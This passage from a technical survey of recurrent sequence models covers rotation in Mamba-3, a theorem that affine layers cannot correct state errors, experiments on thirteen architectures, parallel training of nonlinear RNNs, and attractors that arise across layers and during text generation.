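The test length was only 1.4 times the longest training length. Chung and colleagues trained Mamba-3 on parity up to length 60. Its accuracy stayed at or above 90% up to length 200 with one layer and 300 with two. They attribute such limits to errors that accumulate in the state.

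### Rotation in pretrained language models

Liang and Song also altered the rotations in two pretrained Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters, leaving the decay factors unchanged. One is a single-input model and the other is a multi-input model, which makes several writes to each head at every token. For comparison, they swapped decay factors between heads. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on the last 100 tokens of passages from books.

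| Change | Single-input, 2K tokens | Single-input, 64K | Multi-input, 2K | Multi-input, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
| Angles set to zero | 68.0 | 851.5 | 197.2 | 309.4 |
| Angles reversed | 152.3 | 1,526.5 | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| Angles shuffled among pairs | 50.2 | 149.4 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Decay factors swapped among heads | 114.5 | 125.3 | 25.9 | 24.9 |

The models clearly rely on their learned angles, and in the single-input model the damage from removing rotation grows steeply with context length. Removing rotation also hurt the prediction of a passage's final word much more than factual recall, such as naming the country a city is in. Factual recall depends less on the preceding text.

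Part of the damage comes from a mismatch between writing and reading. Because the code applies the accumulated rotations to B and C, an old write and a new readout differ by the rotation between them. Liang and Song removed the rotation for only the last 100 tokens of 64K-token passages. In the single-input model, removing it from B alone raised perplexity to 186, removing it from C alone raised it to 251, and removing it from both raised it only to 43. When neither is rotated, recent writes and readouts match again, but earlier writes are still in the old coordinates.

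They propose that rotation also keeps the state from growing too large. If a channel with decay 0.999 receives the same write of size 1 at every token, its state approaches 1,000. With a rotation of 10° per token, successive writes point in different directions and partly cancel, so the state approaches a length of only 5.7. When they removed rotation from the single-input model, the average cosine similarity between the old state and the new write rose from 0.29 to 0.47 at 64K tokens, and the typical size of the state rose from 7.6 to 9.4. This supports the idea, but a 24% increase in size seems too small to explain a 41-fold increase in perplexity. Rotation also doesn't limit growth from writes in random directions, which add up to the same typical size with or without it.

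### Training with and without rotation

Removing a component from a trained model shows that the model uses it, but a model trained without it might perform as well. Liang and Song therefore trained Mamba-3 with and without rotation at two sizes, on 100 billion tokens with a 2K-token context. LongBench-E is a set of long-document tasks, and the standard benchmarks are short question-answering and completion tasks.

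| Measure | 187M, without | 187M, with | 444M, without | 444M, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on text like the training data | 16.32 | 16.18 | 12.68 | 12.60 |
| LongBench-E average | 9.76 | 9.53 | 10.61 | 13.22 |
| Standard benchmark average | 43.63 | 43.43 | 50.18 | 51.08 |

On books, the models with rotation had lower perplexity at every tested length up to 64K tokens, and at 444 million parameters the gap widened with length. But rotation was not necessary for processing long text, since the models without it also stayed stable far beyond their training context and did not show the kind of collapse seen in the altered models. The gain on LongBench-E appeared only at the larger size, and one pair of models per size is too few to establish a trend.

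### Rotation in a non-diagonal layer

*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) combines decay and rotation in Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a relative of DeltaNet. KDA's transition matrix is (I − βkkᵀ)D, where D is diagonal and has a separate decay for each row of the state. The paper allows β up to 2 and negative entries in D. For a state with two rows, D = Diag(−1, 1) and I − 2kkᵀ are both reflections, so a single update rotates the state. With k = (1/2, √3/2), the angle is 120°. Changing the −1 to −0.81 keeps the eigenvalues complex but lowers their modulus to 0.9, so the same update both rotates and decays the state.

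Since these rotations need not share fixed planes, one layer can distinguish different orders of the same inputs. Siems and colleagues prove that a single layer can track the rearrangements of three or four objects, but not of five if its state takes only finitely many values. They trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 32 moves. Only the version with both extensions generalised well to longer sequences for three and four objects, although its accuracy for four declined at long lengths. For three objects, one of the trained heads learned β close to 2 and entries of D close to ±1, as in the construction.

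The extra ability made almost no difference in language modelling. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the extended layer averaged 54.06% on nine benchmarks, compared with 54.09% for ordinary KDA. The language model still learned to use complex eigenvalues, mostly in its first two layers, even though its gates started positive and close to 1. Siems and colleagues do not yet know what function these eigenvalues serve.

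## Correcting errors in a stored state

An affine layer whose transitions have modulus one preserves the differences between its stored values, but it also preserves every error that enters its state. Decay shrinks errors, but it shrinks those differences at the same rate. The tanh unit with w = 2 shrinks small errors while keeping its two stored values apart.

### A stored bit under noise

Suppose a unit stores a bit as +0.957 or −0.957, and a readout recovers it from the sign of the state. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturbs the state at every step.

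Under a perfect affine hold, h → h, the disturbances add up, and the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 2,500 steps it is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. In the tanh unit, each step multiplies the existing error by about 0.17 before new noise arrives, so the standard deviation settles at 0.01/√(1 − 0.17²), or about 0.0101.

| Update | Stored value after 2,500 steps | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of reading the wrong bit |
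|---|---|---|---|
| h → h | 0.957 | 0.50 | 2.8% |
| h → 0.999h | 0.078 | 0.22 | 36% |
| h → tanh(2h) | 0.957 | 0.010 | practically zero |

The decaying unit has less than half the error of the perfect hold but is far less reliable, because its stored value has shrunk twelvefold. The tanh unit keeps its bit as long as no single disturbance exceeds 0.266, which is more than 26 standard deviations. Under that condition, a state that starts at the upper attractor never falls below 0.44.

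### The neutrality theorem

Chung and colleagues prove that no affine layer can do what the tanh unit does. Suppose a layer tracks a finite set of alternatives, such as the six possible orders of three cups, and let c_g be the hidden state that represents alternative g. Some input sequences, such as swapping the same two cups twice, should leave every alternative unchanged. The combined update over such a sequence is called a return map, and in an affine layer it has the form F(h) = Ah + b.

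Their Theorem 1 states that if F(c_g) = c_g for every alternative g, then A is the identity on all the directions that separate the alternatives. The proof is the same subtraction that ruled out two isolated fixed points. For any two alternatives g and g′,

A(c_g − c_g′) = F(c_g) − F(c_g′) = c_g − c_g′.

Since A is linear, it leaves every linear combination of these differences unchanged. If an error δ is such a combination, then F(c_g + δ) = c_g + δ, so the error remains after the sequence.

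Errors can shrink in directions that do not distinguish the stored states. For example, the map (x, y) → (x, y/2) fixes both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and halves any error in y, but errors in x, which distinguishes the two states, persist.

A state-dependent return map can have a fixed point at every c_g and still have slopes below one around each of them. For example, the tanh unit has a slope of 0.17 at both attractors.

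The theorem assumes exact preservation, which Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 cannot achieve because their transitions always contract, but a related result holds without that assumption. Suppose two stored states differ by d, and an error shifts one of them by εd. Any sequence of affine updates turns d into Pd and the error into εPd, where P is the product of the updates' transition matrices. The error therefore stays the same fraction of the separation, whether the updates shrink, enlarge or rotate the difference between the states.

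A trained network might also represent one alternative by several hidden states that the return map sends to one another. Chung and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by using averages. An affine map sends the average of a set of states to the average of their images, so if the return map preserves each set, it fixes each set's average. It is therefore the identity on the directions between those averages. This argument fails if two alternatives have the same average. But if there are finitely many hidden states, the return map permutes them, so repeating the sequence enough times brings each one back to itself, and the original theorem applies to the repeated sequence.

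### How errors accumulate in a trained layer

A trained layer only approximates an exact solution. Let e(t) be its error in the separating directions after t applications of the return map, and let η_j be the new error from application j. Chung and colleagues show that

e(t) = e(0) + η_0 + η_1 + … + η_(t−1).

The errors in this sum do not decay. If the η_j are independent and average zero, their total grows with the square root of t, as in the noise example. If they share a direction, the total grows in proportion to t, so a constant error of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.5 after 50 steps.

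Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are too small to matter much here, and slightly wrong coefficients are a more likely cause of failure. In the Mamba-3 parity model that Liang and Song examined, one pair of state numbers rotated by 179.51° at every 1 instead of 180°. On a string of 1s, that pair would be 90° off after about 184 steps, and its direction would no longer distinguish an odd number of 1s from an even number. Other pairs may drift at different rates.

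### Tests on thirteen architectures

Chung and colleagues trained eleven affine and two state-dependent architectures on three tasks: parity (the group C₂), addition modulo 6 (C₆) and the rearrangements of three cups (S₃). Each model had to report the current state after every input. Training began with sequences of length 2, and the length increased up to 60 as accuracy improved. The researchers then tested lengths from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100 and recorded the longest at which accuracy was at least 90%.

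Two of the architectures, the token-gated and state-gated networks, use the update h → g ⊙ (Wh) + b, where W is a fixed matrix, b depends on the input, and the gate g multiplies each coordinate of Wh by a number between 0 and 1. In the token-gated network, g depends only on the input, so the update is affine in h. The state-gated network's g also depends on h.

Each cell gives the best results from 81 runs for one layer and two layers. A dash means the model did not learn the task even at the training lengths, and 60 means it learned the task but failed at length 100.

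| Model | Parity | Modulo 6 | Three cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Simplified AUSSM | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Linear network with a fixed matrix | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Token-gated network | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
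| Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 (same results) | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The delta-rule models in this table are variants of DeltaNet that add decay and allow negative eigenvalues. Gated DeltaProduct also multiplies two DeltaNet-type matrices at each token.

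The two state-dependent networks reached a length of 1,000 in every setting with all three random seeds. The affine results varied much more. On the cup task, the two-layer token-gated network reached 1,000 with its best seed, but its mean over three seeds was 467, with a standard deviation of 462. Results can also differ between studies. Shakerinava and colleagues had measured 940 for a one-layer AUSSM on addition modulo 6, compared with 200 here. The contrast between the affine and state-dependent models is therefore more informative than the exact lengths for the affine ones.

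The same contrast appeared on two other groups, one with eight elements and one with twelve. The tanh and state-gated networks again reached 1,000, and the best result among the three affine models tested was 500.

### Tracing the errors

Chung and colleagues measured error correction directly by adding noise to the hidden state at step 20 of the cup task and comparing each run with an undisturbed copy given the same inputs. The table shows the median size of the remaining difference for one-layer models, as a multiple of the injected error.

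| Model | Step measured | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated network | 500 | 400,000,000,000 |
| State-gated network | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| tanh network | 1,000 | 0.000005 |

Mamba reduced the error to about a quarter of its original size, but it had not learned the task, and its decay shrinks all differences between states, including those that carry information. The tanh and state-gated networks reduced the error by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps and still distinguished all six arrangements.

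This test measures the whole hidden state, including directions that do not separate the arrangements. Chung and colleagues also used a measure that is closer to what the readout uses. At each step, they averaged the hidden states that belonged to the same arrangement, which gave six centres. They then applied the readout's linear map and divided the typical distance of a state from its own centre by the smallest distance between two centres. As long as this distinguishability ratio is below one half, a state at the typical distance is still closest to its own centre.

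In the state-dependent networks, the ratio stayed below one half. In Mamba and Mamba-3, it was above one half from the start. In the token-gated network and the Mamba with negative multipliers, it started below one half and rose. Most of the spread in these two models at first lay outside the separating directions, where it does little harm, but near the length at which the models failed, most of it lay within those directions.

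The step at which the ratio crossed one half predicted the length at which a model would fail. Across 107 affine training runs on the cup task, the correlation between the logarithms of the crossing step and the failure length was 0.87. Models usually stayed accurate somewhat beyond the crossing, and the median ratio at the failure length was 0.97. The correlation was almost the same for any threshold between 0.5 and 4.

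Some of this correlation is expected, because the ratio measures how much the classes overlap in the readout's input and should therefore rise around the time the readout starts making mistakes. The correlation still supports the view that these models fail through a gradual loss of separation. The evidence that a lack of correction causes that loss comes from the theorem and the noise test.

### Which nonlinear updates correct errors

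Chung and colleagues also trained one-layer networks of the form h → φ(Wh + b) on the cup task, with b again depending on the input, and changed only φ. The networks reached length 1,000 when φ was tanh, replaced negative entries with zero, took a coordinate-wise maximum or minimum, or sorted the entries in pairs. They failed when φ was the identity and when it only normalised the state, either by rescaling it to unit norm or by standardising its mean and variance.

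Chung and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that tanh and the other successful functions work because they can change the slope separately in different directions, depending on the state. Normalisation mostly rescales all directions together, so it shrinks the separations between states along with the errors. This explanation does not always hold. For example, an update that doubles the first of two numbers, leaves the second unchanged and rescales the result to length one has two attractors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so it can protect a bit. The experiment tested normalisation only on a task with six alternatives, using one configuration and three seeds.

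State dependence allows a network to correct errors but does not ensure that it learns to do so. A one-layer tanh network with a rank-2 recurrent matrix reached 1,000 on parity and the cup task but never learned addition modulo 6.

Training can target error correction explicitly. In *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018) attached a second network to the hidden state and trained it to restore earlier hidden states from noisy copies. This second network ran for 15 iterations between inputs so the state could settle at an attractor. On a ten-bit parity task, the combined network did better than an ordinary recurrent network on both new strings and noisy inputs. It also beat a network with the same connections but no training on noisy states, so the extra connections alone do not explain the gain.

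*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes a way to train a nonlinear recurrent network to correct errors in its state. A Transformer first compresses each stretch of text into a memory vector, and the recurrent network learns to predict the next vector from the current one and the next token. Small errors at each step accumulate when the network runs on its own output, so a second phase of training starts from the network's own drifting states and trains it to move back towards the Transformer's vectors.

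### How affine models reach 1,000 steps

Several affine models reached the maximum length on parity without correcting errors. On this task, an uncorrected error is harmless as long as it is smaller than half the distance between the two states.

Parity allows the largest errors of these counting tasks. If the states for counting modulo k lie evenly on a circle of radius r, a readout can tolerate errors of up to r sin(π/k). This limit is r for parity, 0.5r for modulo 6 and about 0.05r for modulo 60. A good result on parity is therefore weak evidence that a model corrects errors.

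The token-gated network's result on the cup task needs another explanation, and the noise test suggests one. The error injected into the network grew by about 5.7% per step, but the separation between its stored states grew too. Such growth does not reduce an old error relative to the separation, but it makes each new error relatively smaller. In the earlier noise example, the stored value of a unit that follows h → 1.01h is nearly 14 standard deviations from zero after 2,500 steps, compared with 1.9 for the perfect hold.

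A state of size 1 that grows by 5.7% per step exceeds the range of a 32-bit floating-point number after about 1,600 steps. Rounding errors grow with the state, so growth does not protect against them. Mamba cannot use this strategy anyway, because its transitions cannot exceed one.

### Long horizons and rewritten states

A layer does not need permanent memory if its errors stay small over the length of the texts it has to read. Reducing independent noise from 0.01 to 0.001 per step means that a state that is otherwise held perfectly takes 250,000 steps to drift by 0.5, instead of 2,500. If the error is constant and in one direction, the same reduction gives only ten times as many steps. Chung and colleagues say that their results do not make affine layers unsuitable for sequence modelling in general.

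The input can also remove errors by supplying the stored value again. In the flip-flop task, each write instruction replaces the old bit and any error in it, so errors accumulate only between writes. Tasks based on groups do not allow this correction because every input is reversible and none supplies the answer again. They are a demanding test of memory, but they do not represent ordinary text, where names and values often recur.

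Computer code lies between these two cases. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 280 million parameters on records of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print part of the result. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with a print statement at least every eight commands. DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 continued to predict the printed values on sessions of 128 commands with a print statement only every 16 commands, but the original DeltaNet and a Transformer did not. The experiment does not show whether DeltaNet used the printed values to correct its state or made errors small enough not to need correction.

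Printed values help an affine layer less when some commands have uncertain effects. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them. An ideal observer assigns probability one half to each order after the swap, discards the order that the printed value rules out, and rescales the remaining probability to one. The rescaling divides by a number that depends on the current state, which an affine update cannot do. Without rescaling, the stored probability halves each time, and after about 126 rounds it is too small for a 32-bit number to hold at full precision. In this small example the layer could overwrite the state with the answer, but a print statement that reveals only part of the state does not provide enough information to do that. Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which the natural affine representation shrinks exponentially in this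 way.

### Training state-dependent networks in parallel

Designers chose affine updates largely for speed. Two affine updates compose into one, so a computer can use a parallel scan, which combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, processing 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. Two tanh updates do not combine into another tanh update, so for a long time researchers had to run such networks one step at a time during training.

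Newton's method starts with a guess for the whole sequence of states, replaces the update at each step with its tangent at the guess, and solves the resulting affine recurrence with a parallel scan. It then uses the solution as the next guess.

For the tanh unit with w = 2 and a starting state of 0.5, the next four states are 0.762, 0.909, 0.949 and 0.956. If the initial guess for each of these four states is 0.9, one round gives 0.762, 0.918, 0.951 and 0.957. A second round matches the true values to three decimal places.

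Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, used this method to train modified GRUs and LSTMs with about 7 billion parameters. Three rounds were enough in all their experiments, and training was up to 665 times faster than a simple sequential implementation. They made the recurrent weight matrices diagonal to reduce the computation in each round, so different units no longer interact within the recurrence. A single layer of either the modified GRU or the modified LSTM scored 100% on parity, compared with 51% for Mamba-2.

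Mamba-2 was still the best language model, with a perplexity of 8.62, compared with 9.16 for the LSTM variant, 9.19 for the GRU variant and 9.55 for a Transformer. *M²RNN* (2026) attributes the weaker language modelling of current nonlinear networks mainly to their smaller states rather than to nonlinearity itself.

*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of Newton rounds to the largest Lyapunov exponent. When the exponent is negative, small errors in the guess die out along the sequence and the method converges quickly, but when it is positive, they grow. For the chaotic Lorenz system over 30,000 steps, the method needed 30,000 rounds, so it had no advantage over running the steps in order. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports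 the same obstacle when training on chaotic data.

Error-correcting memory can have a negative Lyapunov exponent, which is the favourable case. Near either attractor of the tanh unit, for example, the exponent is about −1.8. In an affine layer, a negative exponent means that all trajectories merge, but in a bistable unit only trajectories in the same basin merge. A network with a negative exponent can therefore still keep a bit permanently.

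Gonzalez and colleagues tested a system of this kind, a particle that moves randomly between two wells. Its exponent was −0.0145, and the number of rounds grew more slowly than the length of the sequence. Their theorem does not fully explain this result, because it assumes a bound on the slopes along every possible trajectory, including those that stay on the unstable boundary between the wells. The initial guess also matters. In the tanh example, guessing zero everywhere makes the slope 2 at every later step, so the values in the first round double from one step to the next, giving 0.76, 1.52, 3.05 and 6.09.

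However, a network that trains in parallel does not necessarily have several attractors. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the fast convergence of *ParaRNN* to limits on its weights that keep the network contracting. A network that contracts everywhere has a single attracting response, like Mamba. *ParaRNN*'s accuracy on parity shows that its nonlinearity is useful, but not that the network stores values at separate attractors.

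To avoid repeated parallel scans, Farsang, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *Riccati State Space Models*, update each number x in the state to (ax + b)/(cx + d), where the coefficients depend on the input. Two of these nonlinear maps compose exactly into a third of the same form, so one scan is enough. The model took 22–33% less time than a comparable nonlinear model that needs repeated scans.

But a map of this form cannot correct errors at both of two stored values. Unless it leaves every number unchanged, it has at most two fixed points, and when it has two, the slopes there are reciprocals. For example, x → 2x/(x + 1) has fixed points at 0, where the slope is 2 and errors grow, and at 1, where the slope is 1/2 and errors shrink. Every return map in this layer has the same form, so it has the same limit. Farsang and colleagues restrict the coefficients so that every update contracts.

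De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, start from a bistable unit and let it settle completely between inputs, so its state is always +α or −α. A strong input sets the state to one of these values, and a weak input leaves it there. In their first version, a weak input also returns a slightly disturbed state to the nearer value, and so corrects small errors. To make the unit fit a parallel scan, they replaced this step with a plain copy, h → h. The final unit is a gated affine update with gates of exactly 0 and 1. It can keep a bit indefinitely because digital copying adds no error, but it would not remove an error from another source. Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues, in *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs*, report that the unit performs worse than other parallelisable recurrent networks on complex tasks.

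## Attractors across layers and in text generation

An affine layer has at most one attracting response to a given input and cannot correct errors in its own state. A complete language model is not affine, because each layer's output sets the next layer's coefficients and, during generation, the model's output becomes its next input. An ordinary Mamba stack can have several attractors only when its output is fed back as input.

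### The joint state of a stack

Take two layers with one state number each, x in the lower layer and y in the upper one. When the model reads a token u, they follow

x′ = a(u) x + b(u) and y′ = α(x′) y + β(x′).

Each layer's update is affine in its own state, but the joint update is nonlinear because y′ contains the product of α(x′) and y, which both depend on the joint state.

Influence runs upward only, an arrangement that *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) calls a cascade. The derivative of the joint update is therefore triangular:

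J = [[a, 0], [c, α]], with c = a(α′(x′) y + β′(x′)).

The zero in J arises because x′ does not depend on y. In layers with many state variables, a, c and α become matrices, and J is block-triangular. A product of such matrices keeps the zero block, and each of its diagonal blocks is the product of one layer's own transitions.

The coupling c can still amplify a difference temporarily. With a = α = 0.5 and c = 2, a difference of 1 in x produces differences of 2, 2 and 1.5 in y over the next three steps, but only 0.04 after ten steps. The difference cannot grow indefinitely because y does not feed back into x.

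A stack has one response per input under three assumptions. Every transition must multiply distances by at most some ρ < 1, the states must stay in a bounded region, and the upper layer's coefficients must be Lipschitz there, meaning that they change by at most a constant times the change in x. Let D_t and E_t be the differences in x and y between two copies that read the same text. Then D_t ≤ ρ^t D_0 and E_t ≤ ρE_(t-1) + K D_t, where K depends on the Lipschitz constant and the size of y. Solving this gives

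E_t ≤ ρ^t (E_0 + K t D_0).

The factor t grows more slowly than ρ^t shrinks, so E_t tends to zero. The same argument applies to each further layer. Mamba's normalised inputs and smooth coefficient functions satisfy the assumptions, and the short convolution only adds a delay of a few tokens.

*Global entrainment of transcriptional systems to periodic inputs* (2009) proves the continuous-time version, assuming the derivative that couples the two systems is bounded. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) handles triangular networks by weighting each coordinate differently when measuring distance. In the example with c = 2, the distance 10|x − x̃| + |y − ỹ| between two joint states falls by at least 30% at every step, so the temporary growth does not appear in this distance.

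An upper layer cannot correct errors in a lower one, because y does not appear in the update of x. If the lower layer tracks parity with a multiplier of −1, the upper layer can apply a threshold at ½ and store an exact 0 or 1, but errors still accumulate in the lower layer. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 per step, the upper layer's stored value is wrong about 16% of the time after 2,500 steps. This fits Chung and colleagues' finding that a second layer did not make affine models reliable on long sequences.

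### Sending the output back down

*Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by running the same layers repeatedly over a text. Each pass receives the previous pass's output, and the passes continue until the output nearly stops changing. Within a pass, the state update is still affine. At convergence, however, its coefficients depend on an output that itself depends on the previous state, and Schöne and colleagues prove that the update from token to token is then nonlinear.

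A minimal example is h_t = 0.5h_(t-1) + 0.5 tanh(1.5z), where z is the value of h_t from the previous pass. Each pass removes at least a quarter of the remaining error, so the passes converge to a single h_t. From one token to the next, the rule has attractors at +0.858 and −0.858 and a repelling point at zero, so it can store a bit and correct small errors in the state.

In experiments by Schöne and colleagues, ordinary Mamba-2 needed at least 16 layers to track the order of five objects over 32 moves, and the 16-layer model failed on longer sequences. The implicit version, also trained on 32 moves, could track up to 128 by using more passes. They also trained implicit language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which outperformed ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. These results show that the feedback is useful, but not that the models store information at separate attractors.

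### Depth treated as time

Work on Mamba uses "attractor" in a second sense, with layer depth playing the role of time. Each layer adds to a token's vector representation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the path through the layers vertical and the path from one generated token to the next horizontal. Each layer normally has its own weights, so the update rule of the vertical system changes at each step.

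A looped model applies the same layers on every pass, so its update rule stays the same. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the states of Huginn, a looped model with attention, tend to approach fixed points as the number of passes grows. Later tokens can converge before earlier ones.

Theorists usually obtain a fixed rule by assuming shared weights and shrinking each layer's effect until depth becomes continuous. Vo, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models*, do this for Mamba with one channel and no normalisation, convolution or linear maps between layers. The first token x then follows

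dx/dt = μx³ softplus(wx),

where t is depth, w is the step-size weight and μ is the product of the learned write and read vectors. Later tokens have additional terms from the tokens before them. If no token starts at zero, there are three cases:

| μ | Starting tokens | Behaviour over depth |
|---|---|---|
| negative | any | all tokens approach zero |
| positive | wx negative for every token | all tokens grow without limit, but slowly |
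| positive | wx positive for some token | some token reaches infinity at a finite depth |

When w = 0, the softplus equals ln 2, and the equation for the first token has an exact solution. If μ = −1, a token that starts at 1 falls to 0.26 at t = 10 and 0.085 at t = 100. If μ = 1, the same token reaches infinity at t = 0.72. In the second case of the table, growth is slow because the step size shrinks as the token gets larger.

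With several channels, μ becomes a matrix. Vo and colleagues conjecture that tokens converge to zero if the symmetric part of this matrix has only negative eigenvalues and diverge if it has at least one positive eigenvalue. They trained Mamba language models with different constraints on the matrix's eigenvalues. Test perplexity was 17.28 with only negative eigenvalues, 16.82 with both signs and 16.66 with only positive ones. This order fits their view that convergence to zero is harmful, but perplexity doesn't show whether any tokens converged.

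### Attraction to the first token

Real Mamba models normalise their token vectors, which rules out growth to infinity. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, therefore put every token on a sphere of radius one, where only its direction can change. Token l moves according to

dx_l/dt = P(A_l1 x_1 + … + A_ll x_l).

The diagonal matrix A_lj weights the contribution of token j, and P removes the part of the sum that points along x_l.

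The first token depends only on itself. Their theorem about it assumes that the symmetric part of the write-read matrix S is positive definite and that each channel's step size depends only on the size of that channel's own coordinate. If one coordinate starts largest and none is zero, the token converges to that coordinate's axis, because the largest coordinate has the largest step size and grows fastest, while normalisation shrinks the others. With two channels, (0.8, 0.6) converges to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) converges to (0, 1), which are attractors with separate basins.

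A second theorem applies when all channels share one step-size rule and one decay rate, S is symmetric, and x_1ᵀSx_1 is positive. The first token then stays where it starts, and every other token converges exponentially to x_1 or −x_1, except for a measure-zero set of starting positions.

For two tokens, and with S equal to the identity, let f be the cosine of the angle between them. The equation becomes

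df/dt = r f(1 − f²), with r > 0.

This has attractors at f = 1 and f = −1 and a repelling point at f = 0, so the second token turns towards the first or directly away from it. The first token is neutrally stable, so if a disturbance rotates it, it stays rotated and the later tokens converge to the new direction.

In simulations, the first token usually moved to a coordinate axis and the other tokens followed it. Neither theorem covers this whole process, because one requires channels with different step sizes and the other requires identical ones. A third theorem allows the weights to change with depth, but only if they approach fixed limits exponentially fast and the limit for S is positive definite. The layers of a trained model need not meet these conditions.

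### The test on Falcon-Mamba-7B

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on a pretrained model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, using 170 samples of 16 tokens and 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. They measured hidden attention, the weight of each earlier token when a layer's output is written as a weighted sum. They counted a channel as having an attention sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and the first token dominated in the last layers.

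This is evidence of strong first-token influence, but not of clustering. In their formula, the weight of token j in output l is

(x_lᵀ S x_j) Δ_j exp(−a(Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_l)).

If all tokens had converged to the same vector, only the exponential would vary with j, and the first token would have the smallest weight. A strong sink, where the first token has the largest weight, therefore suggests that this token still differs from the others. Measuring the angles between token vectors at each layer would test clustering more directly.

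Each new token starts its own path through the layers, and the attraction acts along that path, so any clustering of the vectors would not be memory carried from one token to the next. Chen and colleagues found slow heads that still held information about the first token after 8K tokens, but that is a different phenomenon because those heads retain a recurrent state within one layer.

### Two attractors from an affine update

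Generation adds the feedback that a stack lacks. Suppose a model has one state number, reads tokens with the value +1 or −1, and follows h → 0.9h + 0.1x. For either token the update is affine, with one attractor at the token's value. Now let the model write the sign of h and read it back as the next token:

h → 0.9h + 0.1 sign(h).

Closing the loop creates two attractors, at +1 and −1, with a basin boundary at zero. A state that starts at 0.2 moves through 0.28, 0.352 and 0.417 toward +1, while one that starts at −0.2 moves toward −1. If a disturbance moves the state from 1 to 0.5, it returns to 1, but if it is moved to −0.2, it settles at −1.

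This is consistent with the theorem that an affine layer has one attracting response per input, because the theorem applies to trajectories that receive the same tokens. Here, states on opposite sides of zero produce different tokens.

Feeding the model's output back as input can also create an attracting cycle. If the model writes the token whose sign is opposite to that of h, the rule is h → 0.9h − 0.1 sign(h), and the state ends up alternating between +0.053 and −0.053 while the text alternates between the two tokens.

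In a full stack of layers, each generated token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom, so a model can use its own text to correct its state. For example, a model that writes the current parity after each input bit can compute the next parity from that token and the next bit, without relying on an old state. This corrects only what the model writes down, and a wrong token passes its error on to later steps.

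### A bifurcation in the output rule

If the model writes +1 when h is above a threshold θ and −1 otherwise, both attractors exist while θ lies between −1 and 1. When θ rises past 1 and the recurrence weights stay fixed, the state h = 1 no longer produces the token that maintains it, so the upper attractor disappears. At θ = 1.1, for example, a state that starts at 1 falls through 0.8 and 0.62 towards −1. The disappearance of the attractor is a border-collision bifurcation, which a single affine update cannot have.

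A pitchfork bifurcation appears if the output is continuous. With x = tanh(kh), the loop becomes

h → 0.9h + 0.1 tanh(kh).

The slope at zero is 0.9 + 0.1k, which passes 1 at k = 1. Zero is the only attractor when k is below 1, and there are two attractors when k is above 1. At k = 2 they are at +0.957 and −0.957, the same values as for the tanh unit with w = 2.

If the model instead samples tokens at random, writing +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2kh)), the average token is tanh(kh) and k acts as an inverse temperature. The sampled state fluctuates and can eventually cross zero, so the two attractors become long-lived but impermanent states. From 0.957, for example, seven −1 tokens in a row are enough to cross zero.

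### Repetition loops in generated text

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, eventually repeats if the model's context is limited. There are finitely many contexts, so one must recur, and the same continuation follows each time. The argument also works for Mamba in finite precision, because its state has finitely many possible values. However, the upper bound on the time before repetition is astronomically large, and repetition doesn't show that nearby states are attracted to the loop.

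In a purely recurrent Mamba stack, contraction makes the state converge to a single periodic orbit when a word repeats. Suppose that at every point of this orbit, the next token of the word has a strictly higher score than any other token. A small enough disturbance then leaves the choice of tokens unchanged, so the state returns to the orbit. The repetition loop is therefore an attractor of the closed system, and every other word that meets this condition gives another attractor.

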